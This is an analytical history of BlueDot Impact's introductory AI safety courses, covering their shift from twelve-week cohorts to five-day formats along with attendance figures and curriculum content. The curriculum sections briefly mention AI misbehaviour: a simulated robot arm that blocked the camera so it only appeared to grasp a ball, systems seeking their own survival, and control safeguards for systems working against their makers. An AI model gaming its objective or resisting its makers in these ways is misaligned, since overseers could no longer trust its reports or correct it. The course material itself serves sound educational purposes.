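# The shortening of introductory AI safety courses, 2024 to 2025

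## The part-time courses that came first, 2021 to 2023

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing harm. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a paper on the term's meaning, describes an academic discipline that includes both speculative theory about alignment and technical research on topics such as resistance to deliberately misleading inputs. Alignment is the problem of getting advanced systems to act in line with human interests. The paper argues against arbitrary lines between this work and work on bias, misinformation or privacy. Introductory courses have usually separated the two, however. AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Alignment Course*, for instance, dealt primarily with catastrophic risks from future AI systems.

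From 2021 until 2024, most newcomers to AI safety took an introductory course online and part-time, in a small group that met once a week for about three months. The largest provider, BlueDot Impact, then redesigned its courses so that a person could finish one in five or six days.

The three-month course was itself a way to save time. Before 2021, newcomers could read through a large, unsorted body of papers and blog posts, or ask a researcher to explain the basics, which took an hour of the researcher's time and favoured people confident enough to ask. In *Jamie Bernardi*, an article for his old Cambridge college's magazine, Bernardi (2023) recalled that he had needed four years to reach the forefront of the field and had concluded that others needed a faster way in. He went on to co-found BlueDot Impact.

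### From a reading group to an organisation

The course began as an attempt to fix a problem in a Cambridge reading group that discussed technical papers. Newcomers could not follow the discussions and stopped coming, while experienced members kept explaining the same concepts. Dewi Erwan was an organiser at EA Cambridge, a local group of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. In November 2020 Erwan discussed the problem with Richard Ngo, then a doctoral student at the university, who offered to put together a curriculum.

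He assembled it mostly from existing papers, posts and videos, which he put in order and supplemented with short introductions, exercises and discussion questions. An earlier project called RAISE had tried to produce its own teaching material and failed. Its organiser later attributed the two projects' different outcomes to the use of existing material.

Ten leaders of local AI safety groups tried out the first version between January and March 2021, in two cohorts of five. A cohort is the small group that meets for every discussion. For the second round, that summer, Erwan took applications online from anywhere in the world and expected about 50. About 260 people applied and 168 got places, with 28 facilitators, who led the discussions but did not lecture. In a retrospective on the round that started in January 2022, BlueDot Impact reported 450 applications and 342 offers, at a cost of roughly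 £440 per student. The records of these early rounds are inconsistent. In the retrospective, BlueDot Impact counts the 2022 round as the second, although it was the third if one includes the trial with group leaders. Its *About us* gives 400 participants for the year, perhaps because it includes people on other tracks.

Bernardi started running the AI safety course in 2021 and meant to continue his own research alongside it, but the course soon took up most of his time. In August 2022 he, Erwan and Will Saunter founded BlueDot Impact as a non-profit, with a seed grant from a foundation. Members of the same team had also run a course on alternative proteins, and the founders wanted an organisation that only ran courses.

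The course was first called AGI Safety Fundamentals. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities about as broad as a person's. In mid-2023, when it advertised a companion course on AI governance (the laws, policies and institutions that might reduce the risks), BlueDot Impact announced that it had renamed the website AI Safety Fundamentals. It later moved everything to a site under its own name, so the older literature uses three names for what is largely one line of courses.

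### A participant's route in early 2023

The first round under the new organisation ran from February to April 2023. Applicants had until 5 January to apply and could expect an answer by the middle of the month. The previous year's application form had asked for a CV or LinkedIn profile, experience in AI safety and career plans. BlueDot Impact said in its announcement that it most wanted people well placed to do technical alignment research, such as software engineers and students of technical subjects, but expected between a quarter and a half of participants to come from outside this group. It then sorted people into cohorts by their experience of machine learning and their existing knowledge of AI safety.

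Eight weeks of reading and discussion followed. In the second week of the curriculum Ngo compiled for 2022, for example, participants read all or part of four texts on how an AI system might come to pursue goals that its makers did not intend. The reading times Ngo listed add up to 90 minutes. Participants also chose one of three exercises, such as devising a test for whether a neural network plans ahead. Ngo allowed about two hours for the reading and exercise together. The cohort then met by video for an hour and a half to clear up confusion and debate questions such as when it is useful to say that a chess program has the goal of winning.

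The subjects followed a line of argument. In the 2023 version, which BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment (2023)* (2023) preserves, participants could begin with an optional introduction to machine learning and then took up these topics:

- artificial general intelligence, and the reasons for thinking that current methods might lead to it;
- reward misspecification, where designers train a system on a measure of success that fails to capture what they want, and instrumental convergence, the claim that systems with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival;
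- goal misgeneralisation, where a system learns a goal that fits its training but leads it astray in new situations;
- scalable oversight, over two units: ways for people to supervise systems on tasks too hard for them to check directly;
- interpretability, the attempt to find out what goes on inside a neural network;
- governance, and agent foundations, a mathematical approach to how an AI system relates to its environment.

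The course ended with a unit on careers and projects. *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, a set of notes by Reynolds, one of the facilitators, lists between 80 and 110 minutes of material for each of the seven main weeks. For the last of those weeks, his cohort had to choose between governance and agent foundations, and chose agent foundations against his preference. The course taught no programming, and readers need none to follow Reynolds's example of deception, in which a simulated robot arm that was supposed to grab a ball instead learned to place itself between the ball and the camera, so that it looked as if it had succeeded. Ngo told people who mainly wanted practical skills to take other courses.

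For the last four weeks, each participant worked on a project, which could be a piece of writing, a small experiment, or some other first step towards work in the field. BlueDot Impact intended the projects to help participants use what they had read, but in its report on 2023 it called the February projects "totally unstructured and not helpful".

BlueDot advertised about four hours a week, or 48 hours over twelve weeks. The eight weeks of reading and discussion account for 32 of those hours, close to Reynolds's estimate of about 30. Actual hours surely varied, especially in the project weeks, when participants set their own pace. In the summer of 2021 the organisers had planned roughly three and a half hours of reading and discussion a week, but participants who answered their survey reported an average of 4.8. About half of the participants answered, and they were probably the keener ones.

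A course's calendar length is the time from its first day to its last, and its workload is the number of hours a participant should expect to spend on it. The early 2023 course had a calendar length of twelve weeks and a workload of 48 hours, which a person with nothing else to do could have completed in six eight-hour days. Neither measure includes the wait for a course to start. BlueDot launched a course only every four or five months at the time, so someone who had just missed a deadline might be seven or eight months away from finishing.

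### What the weeks were for

The course's 48 hours could fit into six days, but they were spread over twelve weeks, partly for a practical reason. BlueDot wanted people who were already good at something, and it assumed that such people had demanding jobs and could spare four or five hours a week but could not leave work for a course. The other reasons concern things besides knowledge.

One thing the course added to Ngo's curriculum, which was free and public and could be worked through alone, was accountability. Participants had scheduled discussions, and anyone who had not done the reading would have to attend unprepared. BlueDot described these discussions as a mechanism for getting people to engage with the readings and exercises. It is hard to say how well this worked in the early rounds, because at the start of 2023 BlueDot did not know who was doing the reading and had only patchy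 reports of who attended. It built tools to track this during the year, and Jones (2024) could then report in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* that 67% of participants attended the eighth session.

The course also gave newcomers contacts. Someone in a city without an AI safety group might know nobody else with the interest, and the course supplied a cohort, a facilitator who knew the field, and a shared online workspace. Jun Shern Chan, a research contractor at OpenAI, credited the course with introducing him to people he later worked with, which let him leave a job in robotics. BlueDot chose that testimonial for its own website, so it shows that this could happen but not how often it did.

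The third purpose, giving participants time to reconsider their careers, bears most directly on the length of a course, because people tend to make such decisions between meetings. BlueDot Impact argued in its founding announcement that many capable people wanted to work on important problems but needed support before they changed careers. It thought they would be more likely to make the change if they met others like themselves and engaged with the material "over a sustained period". Some participants' accounts fit this. One person in the summer 2021 round had vaguely intended to leave a job for AI safety early the next year, and found it much easier to start planning the move with a regular weekly slot to think about it. Another had toyed with the idea of an AI safety career for five years and came away fairly sure that it was the wrong one.

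BlueDot presented its claim about sustained engagement as a belief, and the early courses could not test it because every participant took the course over the same number of weeks. By BlueDot's own count, more than a third of those admitted in 2022 were working in the field two years later. That figure does not settle whether the claim is true, because the participants had sought out a course on AI safety and many already planned to enter the field.

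The format also made a lot of work for the organisers. In 2022 evaluating applications took two team members two weeks, and logistics took one team member a further three months of full-time work. Much of this came from the weekly schedule. Over eight weeks people fall ill, travel and change jobs, and each time a participant needed to switch cohorts, someone at BlueDot spent five to ten minutes making the change by hand. Other groups nevertheless found the model easy to copy. BlueDot estimated at the end of 2023 that more than 100 local groups were using its curricula. One local version has outlasted the original. *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), run by MAIA, a student group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is still an eight-week reading group.

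### Four ways to shorten a course

A provider can shorten a course like this in at least four ways, which affect participants quite differently.

A course can be shortened to fewer days without cutting its hours. BlueDot Impact now offers its technical AI safety course over either six weeks at five hours a week or six days at five hours a day. Both versions total 30 hours and include the same reading and discussion, but participants in the six-day version don't get the days in between, when they might think about their careers.

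A guide that the Centre for Effective Altruism last updated in October 2023 points local organisers to a version of the alignment curriculum in which participants do all the reading inside a single two-hour session each week. Ngo's version has two hours of preparation and an hour and a half of discussion, so the single-session format cuts the weekly workload from 3.5 hours to 2 without changing the number of weeks.

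Splitting a course into several makes each one shorter but doesn't necessarily reduce the total hours. By October 2024 the alignment course took about five hours a week for twelve weeks, or 60 hours in total. If a provider offered the eight weeks of discussion and the four weeks of project work as separate courses, they would take 40 and 20 hours. Someone who took both would still spend 60 hours, while someone who stopped after the first would spend 40 and do no project.

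Finally, full-time study can replace part-time study, in which case a course may take fewer weeks but more hours. A two-week programming bootcamp at 40 hours a week lasts a sixth as long as the early 2023 course but requires 80 hours of work, compared with 48 for the course.

AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Alignment Fast-Track* compressed an adapted version of the alignment curriculum into five consecutive days and about 15 hours, compared with 60 hours for the twelve-week course. It both omitted the project weeks, which had taken 20 hours, and cut reading and discussion from 40 hours to about 15.

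## Attendance records and the argument for shorter courses, 2024

By early 2024 BlueDot Impact's software recorded attendance whenever a participant joined a call, and staff used the records to review each round of the alignment course. In September 2024 BlueDot proposed breaking its courses into shorter ones, citing drop-out as one reason. The attendance records are the best available evidence on drop-out, but they only partly support the proposal.

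### The March 2024 round

In March 2024, BlueDot began its first alignment course in about a year, and more than a thousand people applied. In the first week, participants joined an icebreaker call and worked through an introduction to machine learning on their own. They then had seven weekly discussions, followed by four weekly project sessions.

Adam Jones, who developed the curriculum, reviewed the round that summer. Jones (2024) reported in *Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* that 93% of the people who had confirmed a place attended their icebreaker. Jones (2024) reported in *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* that attendance then fell to 75% at the sixth discussion and 74% at the seventh and last. Attendance was 54% at the next meeting, which was the first project session, and 39% at the last project session, and 36% of participants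 submitted a project.

Attendance therefore fell by about 19 points over seven weeks of reading and discussion, and then by 20 points from one session to the next. The course's length does not easily explain that pattern. Jones suspected that BlueDot had caused part of the sudden fall by moving participants into new cohorts for the project phase. Staff wanted people with similar projects to help each other, but many participants ended up meeting at a new time with people they did not know. One facilitator complained that the new groups were much less engaged than the old ones, whose members had formed a bond. Facilitators also thought the suggested projects were too ambitious for beginners. The fall in attendance also overstated how many people stopped working, since several participants continued their projects alone or met their facilitator one to one.

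Jones still considered the attendance excellent. His best estimate for the previous round, in early 2023, was that 44% of participants had come to the last discussion and 17% had submitted a project. The comparison is loose because the attendance estimate is based on poor records and the projects were different. BlueDot Impact said in a note on its changes to the course that the 2023 projects, its first, had been closer to career planning than to research.

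### Fewer people at the discussions, more projects

For the round that started in June, BlueDot dropped the separate week on machine learning and moved the essential parts into the first discussion week. It also added a session on robustness (a system's resistance to people who try to trick it), unlearning (the removal of dangerous knowledge from a trained model) and control (safeguards meant to hold even if a system is working against its makers). The extra session made the discussion part of the course longer, three months before BlueDot proposed shorter courses. Participants had asked for some of the new material, and BlueDot thought it would be tidier for this course to have eight discussion sessions, as most of its others did.

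Jones published the June results at the end of October. The table sets them beside those of the two earlier rounds.

| | February 2023 | March 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks of discussion | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Participants at the last discussion | 44% (estimate) | 71% or 74% | 67% |
| Participants who submitted a project | 17% | 36% | 50% |
| Submitted projects rated high-quality | no figure | 42% | 56% |
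| Participants who submitted a high-quality project | no figure | 15% | 28% |

The last row is the product of the two above it (36% of 42% is about 15%, and 50% of 56% is 28%). March has two attendance figures because Jones gave 74% in July and 71% in October. In October he described both 71% and 67% as attendance at "session 8", but the March round's eighth session was the first project session, which 54% attended, so the 71% must refer to the last discussion, which was the seventh session in March and the eighth in June.

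Jones suspected that the extra week had lowered attendance. People leave a course gradually, so fewer will remain after eight weeks than after seven. His confidence varied within the review. He wrote in the summary that the extra week might explain the fall, and later that it probably did. Elsewhere he called it plausible that June had gone better, since people had stayed for an additional week, and added that nobody could know how the round would have gone without it.

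The figures are not enough to settle the question. In July, Jones had argued that one session fewer made little difference to such comparisons, because attendance in March had dropped by only one point between the sixth and seventh discussions. On that estimate, an extra week would account for one of the four points. His two figures for March differ by three points, nearly as much as the change he was trying to explain. Chance could also have produced the four-point change. Even with 500 participants in each round, which is probably an overestimate, two equally good courses would differ by four points or more about one time in six.

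Comparing attendance at the seventh discussion in both rounds would have held the number of weeks constant, but the courses differed in other ways. The June round ran through the northern summer, when people travel, and no longer had an introductory week. BlueDot had also rewritten its application questions and adverts between the rounds, so the participants may have differed too. Comparing the rounds therefore cannot separate the effects of these changes. An experiment could have done so, for instance by randomly assigning some cohorts to a version without the added session.

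The same difficulty applies to the improvement in projects, although a rise from 36% to 50% is harder to attribute to chance. In June participants stayed in the same cohort from the discussions through to the end of their projects. BlueDot gave them templates for planning and writing up a project, along with examples of good work from March. They set goals, reported to their cohort on whether they had met them, and had to comment on each other's work. Jones thought these changes might explain why fewer people left at the start of the project phase, but said he was uncertain which of them were responsible. Participants mostly credited the accountability. In BlueDot Impact's interviews during the round, several also praised the planning template, which had given them confidence and sometimes better ideas.

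BlueDot Impact also tested whether commenting on project proposals helped participants. Staff chose half of the proposals at random and suggested ways to narrow the project or make it more useful. Of the 41 participants who received comments, 78% submitted a project, compared with 85% of the 40 who did not. Judges rated 49% of the submitted projects in the commented group as high-quality, compared with 60% in the other group. Neither difference was statistically significant, but BlueDot had expected at least a small benefit. The result is a reason for caution about the templates and check-ins, which sounded just as sensible but had no comparison group because everyone in the June round received them.

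The test also gives some idea of when participants left the June course. About four in five of those who handed in a proposal in time for the test later submitted a project. Only half of all participants submitted a project, so most of those who didn't had probably left before they had a proposal.

The rise in quality is less certain than the rise in numbers. Jones (2024), in *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, defined a high-quality project as new, clearly communicated work that was directly relevant to AI safety and likely to be useful to others. In June, BlueDot formally hired judges for the first time, having previously relied on staff, contacts and facilitators, and the new judges may have been more generous. The write-up template would also have helped participants score better on clarity without necessarily improving their research. Jones thought that participants'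 sense of what makes a good research idea had mostly gone from poor to okay.

### A proposal to split the courses

In its list of blog posts, BlueDot Impact dates the proposal for modular courses to 16 September 2024 and names Jones as its author. By then the June discussions were over, but participants were still working on their projects. Jones would have known that project submissions had doubled between 2023 and March 2024, but not that they would later reach 50%.

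BlueDot Impact had two courses at the time, on alignment and on governance, and Jones described them as having the same thirteen-week structure:

- four weeks for the icebreaker and introductory material on AI;
- four weeks of core content on alignment or governance;
- five weeks of projects.

On its course page, BlueDot advertised the October alignment course as twelve weeks long, with four for the project. A new round started about every four months.

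Jones suggested splitting each course into three. The first would be a five-session introduction to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on roughly the scale of the industrial revolution. It would cover how developers build AI systems, what they are building and why, the risks, the benefits, and the main areas of AI safety. Anyone could start at any time, without applying, and work through it alone. A computer or other participants would mark the exercises. People could then apply for a core course of about four weeks, which would keep the cohort and facilitator, and afterwards take a separate, optional project course.

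Someone who took all three would do roughly as much work as before, because the proposal shortened courses by splitting them. It did not call for study on consecutive days, although Jones mentioned a hackathon or an intensive writing week as alternatives to the project course. The introduction that BlueDot launched that December was quite different from his sketch. Its live cohorts met for three hours a day over five days, according to BlueDot Impact's *Launching a 5-day Intro to Transformative AI course*. Jones also did not cite the faster pace of AI progress, which BlueDot Impact later gave as a reason for redesigning its courses.

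His eight reasons for the split concern recruitment, attendance and staff time. Only one, the boredom of people who had to repeat material, has much to do with learning.

### Getting people onto a course

Someone who decided to take a course might have to wait months for the next round, and Jones expected enthusiasm to fade in the meantime. BlueDot Impact had already reduced the longest wait from about a year to about three months. It had also cut the time between the application deadline and the first discussions, from 20 days in March to 15 in June. Most of the remaining wait was the gap between rounds, which depended on course length because BlueDot ran its courses back to back. A thirteen-week course could start about once every three months (elsewhere in the proposal, Jones put the gap at four months), while a four-week course might start every month. A self-paced introduction would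 remove the wait. Jones did not estimate how many people BlueDot lost because of the wait.

He had less evidence that a long commitment puts people off. Other groups that had run BlueDot's courses had reportedly found that fewer people signed up for one long course than for two shorter ones. He did not name the groups or give figures, but added that he would be keener on a shorter course himself if he were unsure about applying. He noted that BlueDot could easily test this. Such a test would need to track how many people return for the second course as well as how many sign up for the first, because those who do not return miss the second half of the material.

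To support the claim that the application form deterred people, Jones reported that only about half of those who reached it through a LinkedIn advert applied. He accepted that not all of the others would have taken a course that required no application. People from LinkedIn adverts had also been poor recruits. Jones found that in the March round BlueDot accepted 14% of them, the lowest share from any source. A third of those accepted dropped out, compared with 17% of all participants, and none submitted a high-quality project. However, the group was small, and the adverts later improved. In June BlueDot paid LinkedIn about £76 for each application and £228 for each accepted applicant, so it accepted one in three. If half of the people who reached the form gave up there, BlueDot was paying about £38 to bring each person that far. The form therefore looks expensive, but mainly for recruitment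 by advert. About 60% of the participants accepted in March had come through a recommendation, and the figure of one half does not cover them.

The reason with the most data behind it was that BlueDot was not very good at choosing participants. Staff had rated every applicant in March on a scale from "strong no" to "strong yes", and Jones compared the people in the top category with the other participants:

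| | "Strong yes" applicants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted a high-quality project | 14% | 12% |
| Missed at most one session | 28% | 30% |
| Singled out by their facilitator as promising | 11% | 5% |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. Jones's explanation for the rest was that the strongest applicants were often keener but also busier, and that some already did project-like work in their jobs. He also looked up a few people BlueDot had rejected and concluded that it should probably have taken them.

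These figures show that the ratings did little to distinguish between accepted participants. They cannot show how rejected applicants would have done on the course, and the ratings may have been more useful for screening out unsuitable applicants than for ranking suitable ones. Another of Jones's comparisons is partly circular. He reported that participants staff had rated "neutral" made up 20% of strong participants and 25% of all participants, and took this as evidence that the ratings had some value. But he counted anyone with a "strong yes" rating as a strong participant, so the neutral group was bound to be underrepresented among strong participants.

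*Top Mistakes in AI Alignment Course Applications*, BlueDot Impact's analysis of the June round, found that 54% of rejected applicants had been too vague about how the course would help them contribute, and another 35% had misunderstood what the course was for. A language model sorted the rejections by reason, and staff checked samples. A newcomer could easily make either mistake, but might not after five introductory sessions. This supports Jones's idea that BlueDot could judge borderline applicants better after seeing how they responded to the material, though he had no data on whether it could.

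Better selection would not have created more places, either, because BlueDot could usually admit only as many people as it had facilitators for. Jones therefore wanted the introduction to run without facilitators. Participants would lose more from this than from any other part of the plan. In the survey after the March round, half of the answers about what had been most valuable mentioned the group discussions, and a fifth mentioned the facilitators. Jones acknowledged that something would be lost and proposed more reading and exercises to make up for it.

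### Repeated material

BlueDot Impact estimated that the alignment and governance courses shared almost two-thirds of their content. That estimate included the project weeks, and Jones acknowledged that the true overlap was debatable because participants could do a different project each time. Some people who had taken both courses said they were bored, and others hesitated to apply for a second one. It is unclear how many people this affected, but the number was not negligible. Many of the June alignment participants BlueDot Impact interviewed had applied for the governance course or intended to.

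A separate introduction is clearly better for these people, but it doesn't help someone who takes only one course. BlueDot could have helped these people with less work by letting them skip the weeks they already knew. Jones raised the possibility of allowing this in the new introduction too, but left the question open.

Jones also argued that repetition took up staff time. He had the idea for modules while designing a course on AI regulation, when he realised that he was writing the introductory sessions again for people who had mostly taken the governance course already. Staff then had to maintain each copy of a session separately, reading the feedback, checking how the readings were doing and replacing outdated ones. The organisation had a staff of about five, and Jones reported that developing the curriculum had taken more of their time than anything else in the March round.

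The amount of work shorter courses would save is hard to estimate. Jones expected the June curriculum to take 70 to 80% less work than the March one, partly because five of the eight sessions would stay mostly the same, so much of the work would not need repeating. Shorter courses would also add work, because monthly rounds would mean scheduling cohorts every month. Jones warned that BlueDot would need much better systems to manage this.

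### Drop-out and deferral

Jones claimed that the longer a course lasts, the more likely something is to interfere with it, and that attendance tends to decline over time, both at BlueDot and in online courses generally. The March figures show such a decline. Slightly more than half of the fall in attendance between the icebreaker and the first project session came at the end, when BlueDot changed people's cohorts and the kind of work they did. In June, with fixed cohorts and more support, that fall was considerably smaller, even though the discussions had lasted a week longer.

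Attendance also varied by occupation. According to Jones, professionals missed an average of 1.8 sessions each in March, undergraduates 3.2 and high-school students 3.4. He supposed that people with jobs keep more regular hours, and that those who sign up for a course on top of a job are more serious about it. If so, BlueDot could raise attendance by admitting more professionals, whatever the length of the course, and Jones planned to keep giving them priority.

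There is little direct evidence on why people left. BlueDot sent its survey after the March round to everyone it had accepted, including those who had dropped out early, but Jones did not report the drop-outs' answers separately. BlueDot also invited several people who had dropped out of the June round to the interviews it held that summer, and none replied. Everyone it interviewed had completed the discussion phase. Almost all of them described themselves as very busy, so time pressure is a reasonable guess at why others gave up. BlueDot's count of drop-outs for March is also doubtful. That round was the first in which software automatically removed anyone who missed two sessions in a row, and a bug caused it to remove some people it should have kept.

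Deferral was the last of the eight reasons. A participant who falls ill in the sixth week of a thirteen-week course can either carry on with gaps or wait about three months and repeat five weeks of material. Jones thought that some people in this position never came back. With four-week modules, they would lose a few weeks at most. He gave no figures for deferrals, but the weekly timetable clearly did conflict with participants' other commitments. In the March round, BlueDot received 1,052 requests to switch cohorts, and staff had to handle 15% of them by hand.

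### What the split might cost

One of the two main risks Jones named was that a BlueDot certificate would come to mean less. BlueDot Impact believed people trusted its certificates because its graduates tended to be very good, and an introduction open to everyone would produce graduates who had not been selected. The exercises would also be easy to cheat on, since BlueDot did not plan to time or supervise them. By comparison, to earn a certificate for the March course, participants had to attend almost all the discussions, or attend most of them and submit a project of at least moderate quality. For the October course, they had to attend six discussions and submit a project.

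Jones thought BlueDot could limit the damage by explaining clearly what each certificate meant and giving a more impressive one to people who completed an introduction, a core course and a project. He considered giving no certificate for the introduction, but expected this to make it less attractive. He also noted that people already listed BlueDot on their LinkedIn profiles after working through the curriculum alone or taking a version someone else ran.

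The other risk was that fewer people would go on to do a project. Under the existing arrangement, project sessions followed automatically the week after the eighth discussion, with the same people at the same time. Under the new one, participants would have to sign up for another course and probably join another cohort. BlueDot believed that a similar break in March, when it moved people to new cohorts, had driven them away, and it had just spent a round undoing that change. Jones also acknowledged that participants had submitted more and better projects when projects became closer to compulsory, but so much else had changed at the same time that he could not say whether this was the cause.

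Jones also saw reasons to move the project into a separate course. He knew a couple of people who already worked on AI safety and had decided against the course because they did not want to do a project. Other participants had asked to do more than one project. A separate course would attract people who wanted to do a project, and he hoped they would work harder and help each other more. He also hoped that an easier start would bring in so many more people that the number of projects would rise overall, even if a smaller share of participants did one. He called both hopes highly speculative.

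The June results raised the standard that a separate project course would have to meet. Half of the participants in that round submitted a project, as did four in five of those who had handed in a proposal. If people who enrolled in a separate course also submitted projects at the four-in-five rate, 62 or 63 of every 100 people on a core course would have to enrol for BlueDot to get as many projects from them as before. Jones himself thought the benefits of detaching the projects were smaller and less certain than those of a separate introduction, and suggested that BlueDot could create the introduction first and leave the projects where they were.

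## The first five-day courses, December 2024 to mid-2025

The first course in the new format, BlueDot Impact's *Intro to Transformative AI*, ran from Monday 2 to Friday 6 December 2024, eleven weeks after Jones proposed splitting the longer courses. It had 20 places. Applications closed on Thursday 28 November, and BlueDot promised decisions by the next day. Participants started four days after the deadline and could finish eight days after it. Applicants to the March 2024 alignment course had waited 20 days between the deadline and their first discussion.

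Participants began with a one-hour icebreaker. For each of the five sessions, they spent two hours on readings and exercises, then an hour and a half on a video call with a facilitator and about five other participants. BlueDot scheduled the calls around people's availability, including in the evenings, and told applicants that they could fit the course around full-time work. To earn a certificate, participants had to attend all five sessions and complete the required readings and exercises.

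BlueDot advertised the workload as about 15 hours, or three hours a day, but the parts it listed add up to 18.5 hours. Each day had the same planned hours as a week of Ngo's curriculum. Participants in summer 2021 reported spending 4.8 hours on each week of that curriculum. If people on the five-day course spent that long each day, those with eight-hour jobs would have had about 13 hours of work and study a day.

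The course was free, with an optional payment at the end, and BlueDot said it cost them roughly £600 per participant to run. BlueDot gave the same figure for its twelve-week alignment course, which had about four times the hours. The two courses are unlikely to have cost the same, and BlueDot probably copied the sentence from one advert to the other, so the figure doesn't show whether shorter courses saved money.

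### What participants studied

The first session of BlueDot Impact's course covered what AI is, how developers train it and what it can do. The second covered the pressures on developers to build more powerful systems. The third was about the ways AI might improve the world, and the fourth was about its risks, from present harms to threats to human survival. In the last session, participants discussed how they could contribute to AI safety.

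The current reading lists give a fair idea of the level of the courses, although BlueDot has revised them since and some of the texts date from 2025. *Unit 3*, on the benefits, has 80 minutes of reading, which would leave 40 minutes for exercises. Two of its five texts are by heads of AI companies: *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and *Moore's Law for Everything* by Sam Altman of OpenAI. *Unit 4*, on the risks, also has 80 minutes of reading. It includes *What failure looks like* and *Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, two essays that readers without a technical background can follow.

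Much of this material was familiar. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2*, which seems to come from the older governance course, covered AI's promise and perils together in 2 hours and 20 minutes of reading, including Amodei's essay. The introductory course spread the same subject over two sessions totalling 2 hours and 40 minutes, so on this subject at least, the shorter course had slightly more reading. The essay also reached people on the twelve-week alignment course. In the blog *Blue Dot AI Alignment Course* (2024), a participant describes turning to it for relief after a depressing text on how people might stumble into an AI catastrophe.

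### Changes from the proposal

Jones had proposed a five-session introduction. BlueDot kept the number of sessions and most of the outline, but it put the benefits before the risks and ended with how to contribute instead of the survey he had planned of the main areas of AI safety. It also kept his idea that newcomers should take the introduction first and a specialised course afterwards.

It dropped the self-paced format, however. The December course had fixed dates, an application form and a facilitator for every group.

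BlueDot Impact does not seem to have explained the change. In its launch announcement, it cited the speed of AI progress, which is a reason to finish a course quickly but is irrelevant to whether the course should have a facilitator. On the course page, it said that participants valued the live sessions over studying alone, but it had used the same sentence to advertise the twelve-week course. BlueDot came closest to explaining the change when it warned applicants to the next five-day course that it was experimenting with the format and might not run it again. A live course for 20 people was probably easier to try than a self-paced one, which would have needed a new system for marking exercises. BlueDot already had facilitators, an application form and a way of running discussions.

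The live version solved the problem of the long wait, because BlueDot could run it again the following week. It also kept the group discussions that earlier participants had valued. But it did not address the shortage of facilitators, which was Jones's main reason for wanting people to work alone. A course with twenty participants in groups of about six has three or four groups to facilitate, however many days it lasts.

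Applicants still had to fill in a form, though BlueDot told them that they needed no technical background and should apply if unsure. BlueDot had about a day to decide on the last applications, compared with the one to two weeks it allowed for the longer courses, so it may have screened them less thoroughly.

### The three Fast-Tracks

The first AI Alignment Fast-Track started on 9 December, the Monday after the introductory course ended. It also had 20 places, and BlueDot advertised it to people with machine learning skills. Someone who took both courses could go from the basics of AI to current alignment research in twelve days.

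BlueDot Impact followed with a governance course, the *AI Governance Fast-Track*, in January. Participants first studied the policies of governments and leading AI companies, then the main debates among people who work on policy. BlueDot aimed the course at, among others, policy professionals who were suddenly getting questions about AI. It expected applicants to already know how a bill becomes a law, and referred anyone who wanted to learn about the technology, its benefits or its risks to the introductory course.

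Both Fast-Tracks listed the introductory course "or equivalent" as a requirement. Someone interested in both subjects could now take the introduction once and then each Fast-Track, which dealt with the complaint about repeated material. The requirement was loose, however, since BlueDot also encouraged people who didn't fit its descriptions to apply.

BlueDot planned to run the Fast-Tracks almost every week. It listed eight rounds on alignment between 6 January and 28 February 2025, and six on governance between 13 January and 28 February. With 20 places in each, that comes to 280 places in two months, if every round ran and filled up. BlueDot had made 342 offers for its January 2022 round, so small weekly courses could reach similar numbers. In its *Template Session Plan* for the March 2024 alignment course, BlueDot asked facilitators to copy out each week's activities only just before the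 session, because it kept improving them during the round. Weekly rounds made it easier to fix a weak session, because BlueDot could rewrite it and try it on new people seven days later.

BlueDot Impact's *Economics of Transformative AI Fast-Track* was for people who worked in economics or were doing graduate study in it. It required no technical background and did not rely on the general introduction. The syllabus, *Economics of TAI Fast-Track*, has two sessions on present AI systems and projected progress, then one each on automation, explosive growth (the idea that AI could make economies grow many times faster than they do now), and distribution (who would get the gains).

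BlueDot Impact offered its *Economics of Transformative AI* course over either five days or nine weeks, making it a forerunner of later courses that people could take over days or weeks. In the advert for the nine-week version, BlueDot promised that participants would have the knowledge and network to begin contributing "by the end of the week", evidently adapting the text from the five-day advert. For governance, BlueDot recommended the twelve-week course to people who could not spare 15 hours in one week. That course took fewer hours a week but many more in total, and it included a project.

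The last rounds of the alignment and governance courses began on 24 February 2025, less than three months after the first five-day course. But BlueDot was still taking applications for the introductory course in spring 2025, 20 places at a time. Later that year, BlueDot replaced the Fast-Tracks with redesigned courses.

### The alignment course in five days

BlueDot Impact lists the twelve units of the part-time alignment course by title. The table pairs each unit with the Fast-Track session that seems closest to it.

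| October 2024 part-time course | Closest session in the Fast-Track |
|---|---|
| 1. AI and the years ahead | none (partly covered in the introductory course) |
| 2. What is AI alignment? | 1. Losing control to AI; 2. What makes aligning AI difficult? |
| 3. Reinforcement learning from human (or AI) feedback | 3. Using AI to align AI, in part |
| 4. Scalable oversight | 3. Using AI to align AI |
| 5. Robustness, unlearning and control | none |
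| 6. Mechanistic interpretability | 4. Understanding how AI systems "think" |
| 7. Technical governance approaches | none |
| 8. Contributing to AI safety | 5. Contributing to AI safety |
| 9 to 12. Testing, developing and publishing a project | none |

The pairing relies on titles, and a Fast-Track session may have covered a subject that its title does not mention. Still, the balance of the course clearly changed. Five of the eight discussion units in the part-time version dealt with methods for making AI systems safer or measuring their risks, compared with two of the five Fast-Track sessions. Two other Fast-Track sessions made the case that alignment is a hard and serious problem, which the longer course had done mainly in its second unit. *Blue Dot AI Alignment Course*, written by a participant, summed up that unit as building a case for why people should be worried.

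The cut to the methods was even larger in hours. Participants in the part-time course spent 20 to 25 hours on them, at four to five hours a unit. The Fast-Track covered them in two sessions, which took seven hours in total.

The third session had the most to compress. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the method by which developers get today's chatbots to do mostly what people want: people compare a model's answers, and the developers train it to produce the kind they prefer. This works less well when the task is too hard for people to judge, which is where scalable oversight comes in. The longer course gave each subject a week. For the second, BlueDot Impact's *Unit 4* sets 100 minutes of reading on four texts, three of which propose or test a particular technique:

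- amplification, in which a person breaks a hard task into pieces and gives them to AI assistants;
- debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other and a person judges;
- weak-to-strong generalisation, in which researchers train a strong model on the answers of a weaker one, as a stand-in for people supervising a system cleverer than they are.

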